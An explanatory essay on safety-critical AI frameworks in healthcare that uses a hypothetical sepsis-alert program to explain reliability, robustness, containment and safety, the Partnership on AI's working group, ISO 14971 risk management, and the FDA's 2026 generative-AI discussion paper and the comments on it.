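# Best-practice frameworks for safety-critical AI in healthcare and other high-stakes domains

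## Where the frameworks came from and what their four goals mean

A best-practice framework for safety-critical AI is a published set of recommended practices for building, testing, limiting and monitoring an AI system whose failure can cause death, injury or comparably serious harm. Industry groups, professional bodies and regulators write these frameworks, often for hospitals but also for aviation, road vehicles, finance and infrastructure. Following one is voluntary unless a law, a contract or an accreditor (a body that inspects and approves institutions) requires it. The four recurring goals are reliability, robustness, containment and safety. Engineers treat these as separate goals, and a system can meet any three while failing the fourth.

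### One hospital program and four goals

Suppose a hospital installs a program that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Treatment has to start quickly, but the early signs, such as a fever or a fast pulse, are easy to mistake for something milder. At regular intervals, the program reads the latest vital signs and laboratory results in each patient's electronic record and computes a score for how likely sepsis is. If the score passes a threshold, it warns the patient's nurse. The nurse examines the patient and, if the warning looks right, calls a doctor, who decides whether to give antibiotics. Real hospitals use software of this kind.

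The program is safety-critical, even though it never touches a patient, because people act on its warnings and come to rely on it to warn them. A missed alert is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. The harm is the injury or death that may follow when treatment starts too late. A hazard doesn't always lead to harm, since a nurse may notice the fever without an alert, so engineers work with risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. False alerts are also a hazard. A patient without sepsis may react badly to an antibiotic, and a nurse who answers repeated false alerts has less time for other patients. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but produces more false alerts, so somebody has to decide how much of one risk to accept to reduce the other.

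A reliable system performs as specified, at a stated rate, under the conditions its makers designed it for. Suppose the specification requires a new score for every patient at set intervals, but an overloaded server skips some scores. The program is then unreliable, although it may still handle unusual data well when it runs, and it can still only issue warnings. If the nurses have kept up their own rounds, no patient is in more danger than before.

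Robustness means that a system keeps performing acceptably when inputs or conditions differ from those expected, whether by accident or by attack. Suppose the laboratory buys a new analyser that reports one result in a different unit. The program's scores go wrong, even though it had worked exactly as specified until that morning. Staff can prevent further problems if they notice at once, switch the program off and go back to checking by hand.

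Containment means keeping a system's actions and their effects within set limits, even when the system is wrong. Suppose an update accidentally lets the sepsis program place antibiotic orders, and a pharmacist, who checks every order, stops the first one. The program's warnings are as accurate as before and nobody has been harmed, but the program is no longer bound by a limit the hospital thought it had set.

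Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, and it is a property of the software, people and procedures together. A sepsis program can therefore be part of an unsafe system even if it scores patients on time, copes with the new analyser and only ever sends warnings. At night, its warnings might go to a workstation where nobody sits, after the hospital, trusting the program, has cut the nurses' rounds. A patient could then die of sepsis that the program correctly detected. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), an agenda for AI safety research, distinguishes specification and validation, which define the system's purpose, from verification, which assesses whether the system works as specified. This program would pass verification, but its specification was at fault because it required warnings to be sent without requiring that anyone receive them.

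The four goals overlap more in practice than in their definitions. In the first three cases, patients stayed safe only because someone outside the program (a nurse on rounds, an alert member of staff, a pharmacist) caught the failure. Without that person, an unreliable, fragile or uncontained program is unsafe. A tester can look for those failures before anyone gets hurt, which is a good reason to keep the first three as separate goals.

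### How the goals came to stand in one list

On 28 September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced a non-profit organisation, the Partnership on AI to Benefit People and Society. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) wrote on behalf of DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, that the group would help formulate best practices on the field's hardest ethical issues. In *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, written for *Fortune*, Parloff (2016) thought the group aimed at least in part to defuse public fears of AI. He also quoted the list of subjects on which the founders meant to recommend practices, which ended with "the trustworthiness, reliability and robustness of the technology".

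That list did not include containment and safety. Both had been added by May 2017, when the Partnership took in 22 new members. The longer wording appears in *FPF Joins Leading Civil Society Groups, Academics and Companies*, a notice from one of those members, the Future of Privacy Forum. The Partnership on AI's *About Us* page gives it as "trustworthiness, reliability, containment, safety, and robustness". Reliability and robustness describe how well a system performs, and the two additions extend the list beyond performance. A sepsis program could be reliable and robust while having the power to prescribe, or while sending warnings when no one was there to see them. Trustworthiness is better read as a summary than as a fifth goal, because doctors and patients have grounds to trust a system only as far as it meets the other four.

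Members of the Partnership on AI also agreed to uphold eight tenets. The sixth includes a commitment to ensuring that AI is "robust, reliable, trustworthy, and operates within secure constraints". "Secure constraints" is close to containment, and the hospital program that may warn but not prescribe operates within such a constraint. Neither the goals nor the tenets come with a failure rate, a test procedure or an inspector, so neither a member company nor its critics could have shown whether it complied.

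The Partnership then divided its subject into "thematic pillars". Data & Society (2017), a research institute that joined in the same month, listed seven, with safety-critical AI first. Under that pillar, the Partnership on AI first named healthcare and transportation as areas where careful use of AI might prevent "thousands of needless deaths". It then said that where AI tools supplement or replace human decisions, people must be sure that the tools are safe, trustworthy and in keeping with the ethics and preferences of the people they affect. Satisfying those ethics and preferences takes more than engineering. For example, two hospitals might reasonably want different thresholds for the same sepsis alert, and no measurement of the software will settle which is right.

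### The working group and its questions

The board of the Partnership on AI decided at a two-day retreat in Chicago to set up both "topic-specific and sector-specific Working Groups" to formulate best practices. The first three groups covered topics (labour, fairness and safety-critical AI) rather than sectors such as medicine. Terah Lyons, the Partnership's first executive director, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that every group had two chairs, one from a company and one from a non-profit (*Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*, 2018).

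The safety-critical group first met on 24 May 2018, at Microsoft in San Francisco. Its chairs were Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, and Ashish Kapoor of Microsoft. The Partnership on AI's *"Safety-Critical AI" Working Group launches in San Francisco* (2018) lists possible projects, including a toolkit for engineers and an assessment of safety-critical systems already in use, from which the group would draw best practices.

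The group's charter, the Partnership on AI's *Safety-Critical AI*, followed that August and consists mostly of questions. Who defines what makes a technology safe? How do the makers of a system choose the constraints and values to build in, and what say should users and regulators have? Which design and training processes make a system safe? What counts as a sufficient measure of success? What should be the role of certification, a formal finding by an outside body that a product or organisation meets stated requirements?

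None of these questions has an obvious answer, even for the sepsis alert. The vendor might call the program safe if it detects most cases in old records. The hospital might ask whether deaths from sepsis fell after installation, and a patient might object to both standards if nobody had mentioned that a program was reading the chart. The person who sets the threshold is choosing both a constraint and a value, because the threshold fixes how many needless alarms the hospital will tolerate for each case caught. The working group recognized this and put "who defines" ahead of "how do we measure", which seems the right order.

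The Partnership's members were well placed to take the questions further. UL (2019), an American company that has worked on product safety since 1894, joined the following year and declared a particular interest in the safety-critical group. The Partnership's research, however, moved in another direction. In December 2019 it released SafeLife, a simulated environment for training AI agents to finish a task without wrecking their surroundings. The Partnership on AI's *Safety Critical AI* page lists SafeLife among the programme's results, alongside support for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures; a 2021 white paper with six recommendations for anticipating harm when publishing AI research; and a 2022 report on ethics review at machine-learning conferences. Meta's researchers cited the white paper when they released a large language model, an AI system trained on large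 amounts of text that produces open-ended text in reply.

These results are respectable, but a hospital can do very little with them. The list doesn't include the engineers' toolkit, the assessment of existing systems, or any recommended practice for a medical device. The work had shifted from places where AI can injure people to the laboratories where researchers build it.

### What the Partnership does now and what it left to others

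In 2026, its tenth year, the Partnership on AI has a research area called "AI Safety" in place of its earlier "Safety-Critical AI". Much of its recent work concerns AI agents, systems that take actions as well as produce text, and returns to the goal of containment under another name. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, its September 2025 report by Madhulika Srikumar and her co-authors, draws on safety-critical industries to argue that the need for automatic monitoring depends on the stakes of an agent's actions, how easily they can be undone, and how much freedom the agent has by design. By these criteria, a sepsis program that orders drugs needs far closer monitoring than one that sends a message, even if both compute the same score.

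Another line of work is assurance, which the Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* defines as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. The Partnership is returning to the charter's questions about measurement and certification, but now asks what would justify trust in the people who do the checking and what would make companies want outside checks. Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, written in collaboration with the Partnership and published in May 2026, proposes an index for judging the quality of AI systems and tries it on three cases, one of them in healthcare. Resaro's business is testing AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in how these questions are answered. The Partnership's *Six AI Governance Priorities for 2026* lists developing assurance practices for high-stakes sectors as work still to be done,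 eight years after the charter.

The Partnership therefore addressed the general question of how to check an AI system and left specific questions to others. Regulators and standards bodies decide what "safe" means for a given medical product. Manufacturers and hospitals choose the constraints and acceptable error rates, and outside bodies issue the certificates. Hospitals have to look elsewhere for guidance on how many missed sepsis cases to accept, but this division is defensible because a coalition of technology companies and advocacy groups has no special authority over that decision.

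The goals have lasted better than the working group. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, and several are the old goals under new names. "Least privilege", which means giving a system only the permissions its task needs, and "interruptibility" are both forms of containment, and "adversarial resilience" is robustness against attack.

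### Frameworks, standards, guidance and law

Documents that pursue these goals differ in how binding they are. The Coalition for Health AI's *Blueprint for Trustworthy AI* (2024) is a voluntary framework, which a hospital may adopt, adapt or ignore. It combines advice from experts in health systems, universities, government and industry.

A technical standard is more exact. A standards body agrees its wording through a formal procedure, so that two inspectors examining the same product look for the same things. The meanings of hazard, harm, risk and safety given above closely follow one such standard, ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. Standards are voluntary by default. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI in Focus Opportunities Risks and Governance* (2026) records that in February 2026 the acting director of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation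 described plans for AI agents that involved voluntary standards. A standard gains force when a regulator accepts compliance with it as evidence, or when a buyer writes it into a contract.

Regulators issue guidance to explain how they read the law and what evidence they expect. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on clinical decision support software sets out which of these programs the agency regards as medical devices. A company may meet the legal requirements in another way, but it then has to persuade the agency that its approach is as good. Companies have no such choice with a law such as the European Union's AI Act, which imposes duties on those that sell or use certain AI systems in the EU. Authorities can fine companies that fail to meet these duties.

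However, writing a vague requirement such as "the system shall be robust" into law does not make it checkable. The National Academies' *Assessing and Improving AI Trustworthiness* (2021) summarises a workshop at which Elham Tabassi of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US measurement agency, described the task as moving from general ethical principles to "specific engineering requirements".

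For the sepsis program, a framework that did this would begin with a written statement of intended use and a risk grade, and derive its requirements from them. It would set reliability targets, to be tested on the hospital's own data, and call for robustness tests, with additional tests if the program included a language model. It would limit what the program may do and provide for human review and a fallback, the safe procedure that takes over when the program fails. A safety case would then argue from the evidence that the whole arrangement is acceptably safe. After installation, the framework would require monitoring, incident reports and a plan for updates. Someone other than the vendor would have to check that all these steps were carried out.

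## Why healthcare is so often chosen first

Organisations that write about safety-critical AI in general tend to use healthcare as their example. The Partnership on AI's safety-critical AI pillar paired healthcare with transportation, but the Partnership's director, Lyons, put healthcare first when she addressed Congress in April 2018. She began her account of what AI could already do with programs that help doctors read scans and find cancers. She also listed healthcare first among both the fields that AI might change radically and the industries it would affect.

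### The pattern and its exceptions

Three months later the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, and the World Health Organization (WHO) set up a joint Focus Group on AI for Health. ITU (2018) announced a two-year effort towards international standards for testing medical AI, with open benchmarks (public sets of test cases), but the group ran for five years. ITU's *Focus Group on "Artificial Intelligence for Health"* reports 24 topic groups, each on one area of medicine, and 36 documents on ethics, regulation, technology and clinical evaluation. At the wrap-up meeting in 2023, ITU recorded that the group would archive work that had not matured and hand the rest to a successor. According to WHO's *Global Initiative on AI for Health*, the work needed a permanent institution.

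In December 2023, American hospitals and insurers made commitments on "frontier models", large models that can perform many different tasks. *Delivering on the Promise of AI to Improve Health Outcomes* (Brainard, Tanden and Prabhakar, 2023), written for the White House, named 28 signatories. Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital group that joined later, put the number at nearly 40. Earlier commitments to the White House had come from AI developers, while these came from organisations that buy and use AI, as Healthcare Purchasing News' *Biden Administration announces voluntary commitments from leading healthcare companies* pointed out. The commitments did not settle whether a signatory was complying with federal law.

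Under the *Health Sector AI Commitments*, each signatory keeps a list of its frontier-model applications, analyses how likely and how severe their harms might be, tests them before use and monitors them afterwards. It also tells users when a text is largely AI-generated and nobody has edited or closely reviewed it. The signatories agreed to work towards outcomes that are fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. "Effective" is the most demanding requirement, because it means a demonstrated benefit in real-world conditions. "Safe" means only freedom from *known* unacceptable risks, so a hospital can meet it by not looking hard for risks. The five qualities apply only "where feasible" and human review only "as needed", and the commitments set no error rate and name no inspector. Their definition of a frontier model also excludes a sepsis alert built for a single task, so a signatory could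 leave the alert off its list.

The most recent case comes from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which funds research on improving care. On 7 October 2026, AHRQ (2026) announced a Super Intelligence for Healthcare Improvement Initiative ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general), with a prize competition to transform healthcare evidence and data. The initiative is more about using AI than checking it. The agency's 2024 call for grant applications focused more on safety, seeking research on how AI affects patients and how to introduce it safely. The funding directory Granted AI lists a March 2026 notice ending that call early, although AHRQ still includes transparency and replication standards for AI among its research priorities.

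The choices made by the Partnership, the ITU and the White House are better evidence of a pattern than the other cases, since each could have picked another sector. WHO and the research agency exist to work on health, and hospitals had no other sector to choose. The White House has continued to pick healthcare under a new president. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care*, a presidential order on exporting American AI gives healthcare as an example of a use.

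Yet none of the three began with healthcare. The Partnership started with topic-based working groups, the ITU set up a group on machine learning in telecommunications networks in 2017, and the White House first collected general promises from 15 AI companies. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that healthcare is usually the first outside sector these bodies name or turn to when they move from principles to cases.

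### How much harm there is to prevent

The usual justification is the size of the possible benefit. Brainard and colleagues cite an estimate that wider use of AI could cut American healthcare costs by hundreds of billions of dollars a year. *A Standardized Radiograph-Agnostic Framework and Platform For Evaluating AI Radiological Systems* (2020), which the Ghanaian company minoHealth AI Labs submitted to the ITU's focus group, starts from a worldwide shortage of radiologists. Where there is no radiologist, X-rays may go unread unless a program reads them.

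Estimates of preventable harm vary more than tenfold. In 2016 Martin Makary and Michael Daniel estimated in the *BMJ* that medical error kills about 251,000 people a year in American hospitals, which would make it the country's third leading cause of death. They had extrapolated from a few earlier studies, and critics objected that an error in a dying patient's care may not have caused the death. In 2020 Benjamin Rodwin and colleagues pooled studies in which doctors had reviewed the records of patients who died, and estimated in the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* that about 22,000 hospital deaths a year were preventable.

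Nearly 41,000 people died on American roads in 2023, which makes hospitals the more urgent place to start on the higher estimate and roads on the lower one. Neither estimate shows how many deaths AI could prevent, since both include surgical mistakes and infections that no diagnostic program would have caught. For a long time there was also little evidence of actual benefit. Morley, Morton and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI*, found that heavy public and private investment had produced only limited success stories in front-line care.

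The argument also has a gap. A large possible benefit is a reason to use AI in hospitals, but it becomes a reason to write safety frameworks for them only once they use AI. At that point, the danger from the software matters as much as the harm it might prevent.

### Regulators, methods and accident investigation

Healthcare has people whose job is to check whether a product works. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised nearly 700 AI-enabled medical devices by the end of 2023, accreditors inspect hospitals, and researchers have long experience of controlled trials. The ITU's focus group could draw on this expertise directly because its vice-chairs included officials from American, European, Chinese and German regulators, according to its chairman (Wiegand, 2019).

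A newcomer can also borrow methods that doctors already trust. An engineer would need years to develop equivalents from scratch, and longer to persuade doctors to accept them. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes a way to test generative AI for accuracy, safety and usefulness. For accuracy, it uses GRADE, a system for rating the strength of medical evidence. For safety, it uses medical-device standards and root cause analysis, in which investigators trace an accident back to the conditions that allowed it.

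However, the regulator's reach is limited. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took several kinds of clinical software out of the legal definition of a medical device, including some programs whose recommendations a doctor can check independently. Two sepsis alerts that do much the same job may face different rules because only one shows its reasoning. The rules for generative AI are even less settled. According to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026), the American Hospital Association was still advising the FDA on possible frameworks on 19 October 2026.

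Reporting of AI incidents is also recent. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required the health department to start a programme for documenting AI-related safety incidents, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. ECRI, a non-profit that studies patient safety, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

Aviation has stronger institutions than healthcare for learning from accidents, so institutional strength doesn't explain why healthcare is so often chosen first. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the airlines and the aviation regulator, investigates civil air accidents and publishes its findings. Under international rules, the sole purpose of such an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Since 1976, American pilots have also been able to report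 near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA. A hospital usually investigates its own accidents, and it may not notice all of them. A plane crash is obvious, but when a patient dies after a program fails to flag sepsis, the death looks much like any other death from sepsis, and the doctors may never learn that the program should have warned them.

### Whether anyone can measure the outcomes

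Hospitals record who recovers, who dies and who comes back, but it is still hard to tell from these records whether a program helps. Suppose the death rate among patients diagnosed with sepsis falls in the year after a hospital installs an alert for it. The cause may be extra nurses the hospital hired that year. Or the alert may have led doctors to diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone.

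A useful alert may be recorded as a false alarm if a nurse responds early and the patient never becomes seriously ill. A randomised trial, which assigns the alert to wards by chance, would separate its effect from most other influences on patients' outcomes. But trials need many patients and a lot of time, and the vendor may have replaced the tested version by the time the trial ends.

The diagnoses are also a problem. Developers train and test a program against "ground truth", the answers they treat as correct, and for sepsis that usually means what doctors wrote down or what a rule extracts from the record. In a 2016 study in *Critical Care*, Chanu Rhee and colleagues asked 94 intensive-care doctors to classify the same five case descriptions. Most were confident they could apply the definitions, but agreement among them was poor. A program can score well against such labels by reproducing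 one hospital's habits and then do badly at a hospital with different ones. The minoHealth proposal describes a similar difficulty in radiology, where developers struggle to collect data diverse enough to show whether a program works across places, ages and sexes.

Performance is easiest to measure in imaging, which may be partly why Lyons led with it. A biopsy can show whether a shadow on a scan was cancer, often within weeks. But patients whose scans looked clear seldom have a biopsy, so missed cancers take longer to find.

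Testing a model on a benchmark is quicker than following patients, but the results depend on which questions the benchmark's creators chose. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) examined 18,707 consumer health queries from six public benchmarks and found four gaps: the range of people represented, the management of chronic disease, the interpretation of clinical documents, and mental-health crises. It argues that the benchmarks provide no evidence of whether models do worse in these areas, even though companies sell chatbots for mental-health support. The paper proposes a standard description of what each benchmark covers, modelled on CONSORT, the guidelines for reporting clinical trials. Medicine therefore offers a useful method for describing evidence, but the missing evidence still has to be collected.

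### Professional duty and commercial interest

Doctors and nurses have a duty to avoid harm and can lose their licences for neglecting it. This helps people writing frameworks, because someone already has the authority and the obligation to question the software. A nurse who doubts a sepsis alert examines the patient, and a nurse who suspects sepsis is supposed to act even without an alert.

But the duty doesn't cover everyone involved. It doesn't bind a vendor's engineers, and several of the 2023 signatories were insurers, whose decisions are more about payment than treatment. The duty also isn't unique to medicine. Pilots have a comparable one, and a stronger incentive to meet it because their own safety is at risk.

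Healthcare is also chosen for reasons that have little to do with safety. *Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2018), the ITU group's founding paper, partly attributes the interest in health to the digitisation of "all types of health information", which gives developers data to work with. It also notes that governments are usually responsible for healthcare, which is a fair reason for a UN agency to get involved. Announcing the group, Wiegand added that health is among the largest or fastest-growing economic sectors in many countries, and took this as a sign that standards were timely.

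Companies say much the same, more enthusiastically. Neal Khosla of Curai Health, which signed the 2023 commitments, says in Fierce Healthcare's *CVS, Oscar Health and Geisinger join 25 other payers, providers* that the healthcare system "desperately needs AI". The first of the five commitments is to develop AI "vigorously", and the fourth is to manage risk.

Healthcare also attracts public sympathy. In September 2025 President Trump issued an order on using AI against childhood cancer, a cause with few opponents. A technology company that wants the public to think well of AI will do better to show it finding a tumour early than targeting an advertisement more accurately. This fits Parloff's suspicion that the Partnership's founders hoped to calm public fears. Such motives don't make the companies' safety work insincere, since a company that sells to hospitals needs their trust, and shared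 standards are one way to earn it. But these motives also give sponsors a reason to prefer the parts of a framework that speed up adoption over those that might stop a product.

### Which reasons survive

Healthcare is a sensible place to start, mainly because regulators have already handled hundreds of AI products and evaluators can borrow from clinical trials, evidence grading and device standards. The professional duty to avoid harm also helps in practice, provided that vendors and managers don't use it to shift their own responsibilities onto nurses. Healthcare isn't the best model in every respect, though, and its frameworks would benefit from copying aviation's independent investigations.

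Preventable harm is a weaker reason to choose healthcare first than it appears, because only the higher estimates put hospitals ahead of roads. Ease of measurement is a good reason mostly for tasks such as imaging, where a separate test can confirm the answer. Available data, market size and public sympathy probably explain much of healthcare's popularity. These are reasons to sell AI there, but they don't show that anyone can make it safe.

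## From intended use to risk grade and checkable requirements

The 2019 edition of ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, gives makers a method for deciding whether a product is safe enough to sell. The maker writes down the intended use, lists the hazards, estimates how severe and how probable each harm is, chooses controls, and judges the risk that remains. The same method applies to software and to physical devices such as syringes.

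### From a statement of purpose to a requirement

The statement of intended use for the hospital's sepsis program might read, "For adults on general wards, the program estimates every 15 minutes how likely sepsis is and alerts the patient's nurse, who then examines the patient. It does not cover children or intensive care, and it does not replace the nurse's rounds." A tester can tell from this whose records to use and who has to receive the alert. The last clause assumes that the hospital will keep up the rounds, which the maker can't enforce. ISO 14971 therefore also requires the maker to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. A hospital short of staff may well cut the rounds, and the maker must include that possibility in its analysis despite the statement.

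The standard distinguishes a hazard, such as a missed alert, from a hazardous situation, in which someone is exposed to that hazard. For example, a patient has sepsis, no alert fires, and no nurse is due for hours. The estimated likelihood of harm therefore depends on two probabilities: P1, that the hazardous situation arises, and P2, that it then leads to harm.

Suppose the wards see 240 cases of sepsis a year and the program misses one in five. Nurses on their rounds spot half of the missed cases in time, so P1 is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. If one in eight of the patients missed by both the program and the nurses suffers serious harm, P2 is 0.125, and the expected number seriously harmed is 240 × 0.1 × 0.125, or three a year. If the hospital then cuts the rounds and nurses spot only a quarter of the missed cases, P1 rises to 0.15 and the expected number to 4.5 a year, a 50% increase with no change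 to the software.

Real estimates are seldom this firm. An ordinary software bug causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur, but engineers often can't say how probable those conditions are. When they can't, under the standard they list the possible consequences and judge the risk from those. A program trained on data is easier to assess in one respect, because testers can count its errors on old records, but the count applies only to patients like those in the records.

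Next, the maker chooses controls. It should first try to design the hazard out, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings and training only for the risk that remains. Giving the sepsis program no ability to place drug orders is a design measure. A notice telling nurses that a low score doesn't rule out sepsis is a warning, the weakest type of control because it works only if nurses remember it.

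One protective measure against night alerts reaching an unattended workstation could be for the program to forward any alert that no nurse acknowledges within five minutes to the phone of the nurse in charge. This requirement is checkable because a tester can send dummy alerts at three in the morning for a week and count how many reach a person. The standard calls for evidence that the control exists and works, and for an assessment of any new risk it creates, such as a phone that keeps ringing while the nurse in charge is resuscitating someone.

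The last step is to judge the remaining risk. ISO 14971 sets no numerical limit, since a single limit could hardly suit both bandages and pacemakers. Instead, the maker sets its own criteria for acceptable risk in advance. If a risk exceeds them and no further control is practicable, the maker may still argue that the medical benefit outweighs it. An auditor can confirm that a company kept to its criteria, but two companies could both follow the standard fully and in good faith while one accepts three serious injuries a year and the other accepts only one. A buyer who sees "complies with ISO 14971" learns how the maker reached its decision, and should also ask to see the criteria.

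### What the AI companion adds

The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American standards developer, and the British Standards Institution (BSI) publish AAMI/BSI 34971, a guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. The 2023 edition keeps the steps of ISO 14971 and adds no new threshold, but it describes hazards that an engineer trained on pumps and monitors might not think of. ISO's committee has since worked on an international counterpart.

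Many of these hazards start in the data. The companion covers records that are wrong, incomplete or unrepresentative, and several forms of bias. For instance, a sepsis program may learn that doctors order a certain blood test when they are already worried. It scores well on old records by detecting the doctors' suspicion, but adds nothing for patients they aren't already worried about. An engineer looking for software faults wouldn't find this problem, because the code works as written.

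The companion also treats overtrust as a hazard. Nurses who have seen the program get it right for months may stop looking for sepsis themselves and so catch a smaller share of the cases it misses. In the arithmetic above, this has the same effect as cutting the rounds, but it happens gradually, without a decision that anyone could question. The companion also covers security, privacy, and systems that keep learning after release, whose risk files may no longer match the program in use.

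All this makes the hazard list longer and better, but the final judgement is no more uniform, because a company that finds a bias in its data still decides how much to tolerate.

### Grading by the patient's condition and the role of the information

A full risk analysis takes months, and regulators need a quicker way to decide how much scrutiny a product deserves. In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a matrix for software that is a medical device in its own right. The matrix assigns a category from I, the lowest, to IV, based on the state of the patient and what the software's information is for.

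| State of the patient | Information to treat or diagnose | Information that drives care | Information that informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

"Critical" covers conditions where accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death or lasting disability, and sepsis clearly qualifies. The columns are harder to apply. Information to treat or diagnose leads to immediate or near-term action. Information drives care when it guides the next test or treatment by helping staff triage patients or spot early signs of disease. It only informs care when it sets out options or gathers facts in one place.

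The matrix grades software by how much harm an error could do, without considering how often errors happen. That is sensible for a first sorting, since a maker can't lower its product's grade by promising accuracy. But the matrix has no separate scale for how independently the software acts. The "treat or diagnose" column covers both software that tells a doctor what the disease is and software that operates a treatment device by itself, although the doctor has a chance to catch an error only in the first case.

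### The FDA's proposal for generative AI

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper issued on 18 August 2026, uses a grid in which independence has its own axis. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what it describes. It covers generative AI, which it defines as models that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" to produce new content (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). That definition excludes a conventional sepsis score but includes one built on a language model, although the reasoning behind the grid applies to both.

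The first axis is how independently the software acts. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, lists four positions: information that points to no particular action, information that directs an action, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The second axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low on the grid, while advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency department ranks high, although both are only information. Among fully autonomous programs, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

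Placing a product on the two axes is harder than it looks. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that informing and directing may lie on a continuum, and that a chatbot can begin with general information and become more directive during a conversation. The FDA would judge by substance. According to Innolitics, adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction doesn't make it less of an instruction. ISO 14971 ranks warnings low for much the same reason.

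A higher position on the grid would call for more evidence. The agency borrows its model from the way medicine assesses doctors, who face examinations and supervised practice because nobody can test them on every case they will meet. The maker would first run the finished device through benchmarks. The paper proposes ten elements, among them recognising emergencies, staying within scope, admitting uncertainty and performing equally well for different groups of patients. Clinical confirmation would follow, by one or more of five approaches in rising order of rigour:

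- a test on past patients' real data;
- "shadow deployment", in which the device runs live while staff can't see its outputs;
- sessions with actors trained to play patients;
- review of real cases by clinicians;
- a prospective study, which follows patients from the start and may be a randomised trial.

Where no single answer is correct, a device could be judged against the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or against the median practicing clinician. The choice matters because a device that only has to match the median clinician can be wrong in many cases that a panel would get right.

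Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's reading, finds three gaps in the FDA's paper. It doesn't specify whether a developer's software is a medical device, how much scrutiny each region of the grid would bring, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes in US law. The second gap is the serious one for anyone who wants checkable requirements, because the grid ranks products by risk but doesn't specify which tests each rank requires.

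Experience with generative AI devices won't fill this gap soon. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics points to a December 2025 clearance for UpDoc, whose product uses a language model to converse and a fixed protocol to make decisions, with a clinician supervising. Even if this counts as a regulated use of generative AI, it is a narrow precedent.

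### What the comments dispute

The agency received more than 500 comments by the 19 October 2026 deadline, and their advice varied widely, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists. Much of the disagreement is about who should bear the risk that a grade describes.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation.

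In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues industry's case. It supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a product on them. Without these, two companies could describe similar devices differently, and reviewers would have no common standard for judging which was right. The Chamber also wants the grid to guide the evidence a company gathers without becoming a new de facto system of device classes.

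Its letter also warns against sharp jumps in requirements between categories. Suppose a program that directs action needed a prospective study and one that only informs did not. The vendor of a sepsis alert that pages nurses could avoid the study by removing the page and showing the same score in flashing red, and the nurses would respond as before. Requirements that rise gradually would remove most of that incentive, although they are harder to write and enforce than a single cutoff.

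The two camps disagree about human review more than their wording suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the consequences axis to reflect whether a human reviews the output before treatment and how qualified that reviewer is. If a doctor's review lowers the risk grade, the review becomes one of the product's safety controls, and the maker needs less evidence. Provider groups can reasonably object that the doctor is then responsible for errors the maker had less duty to look for. Under ISO 14971, a maker that relies on a control to reduce risk has to show that the control works, which suggests a fair compromise. A company that relies on doctors' review to lower its product's grade should test how often doctors catch the program's mistakes.

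Tools that patients use without a clinician raise the same issue. The agency is considering whether they carry more risk, because patients are less able to judge an output. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to presuming that they do and would look at the whole path from output to action. A tool that collects questions for the next appointment is less risky than one that tells a diabetic to change a dose. But a patient who gets dosing advice alone at home has no qualified reviewer, so the Chamber's own test would usually give dosing tools a high risk grade too.

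Companies and regulators also have to decide how much evidence a product needs before it is sold. The FDA asked whether it could accept more uncertainty at authorisation in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics argues strongly that it should, because a study before launch covers only one version of a product in one population and can bankrupt a young company, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. These arguments are plausible, though the firm sells the engineering work that such monitoring would require. But monitoring finds a failure only after it has affected patients, which may be tolerable for a program that shows a score to a nurse but is much less so for one that gives drugs.

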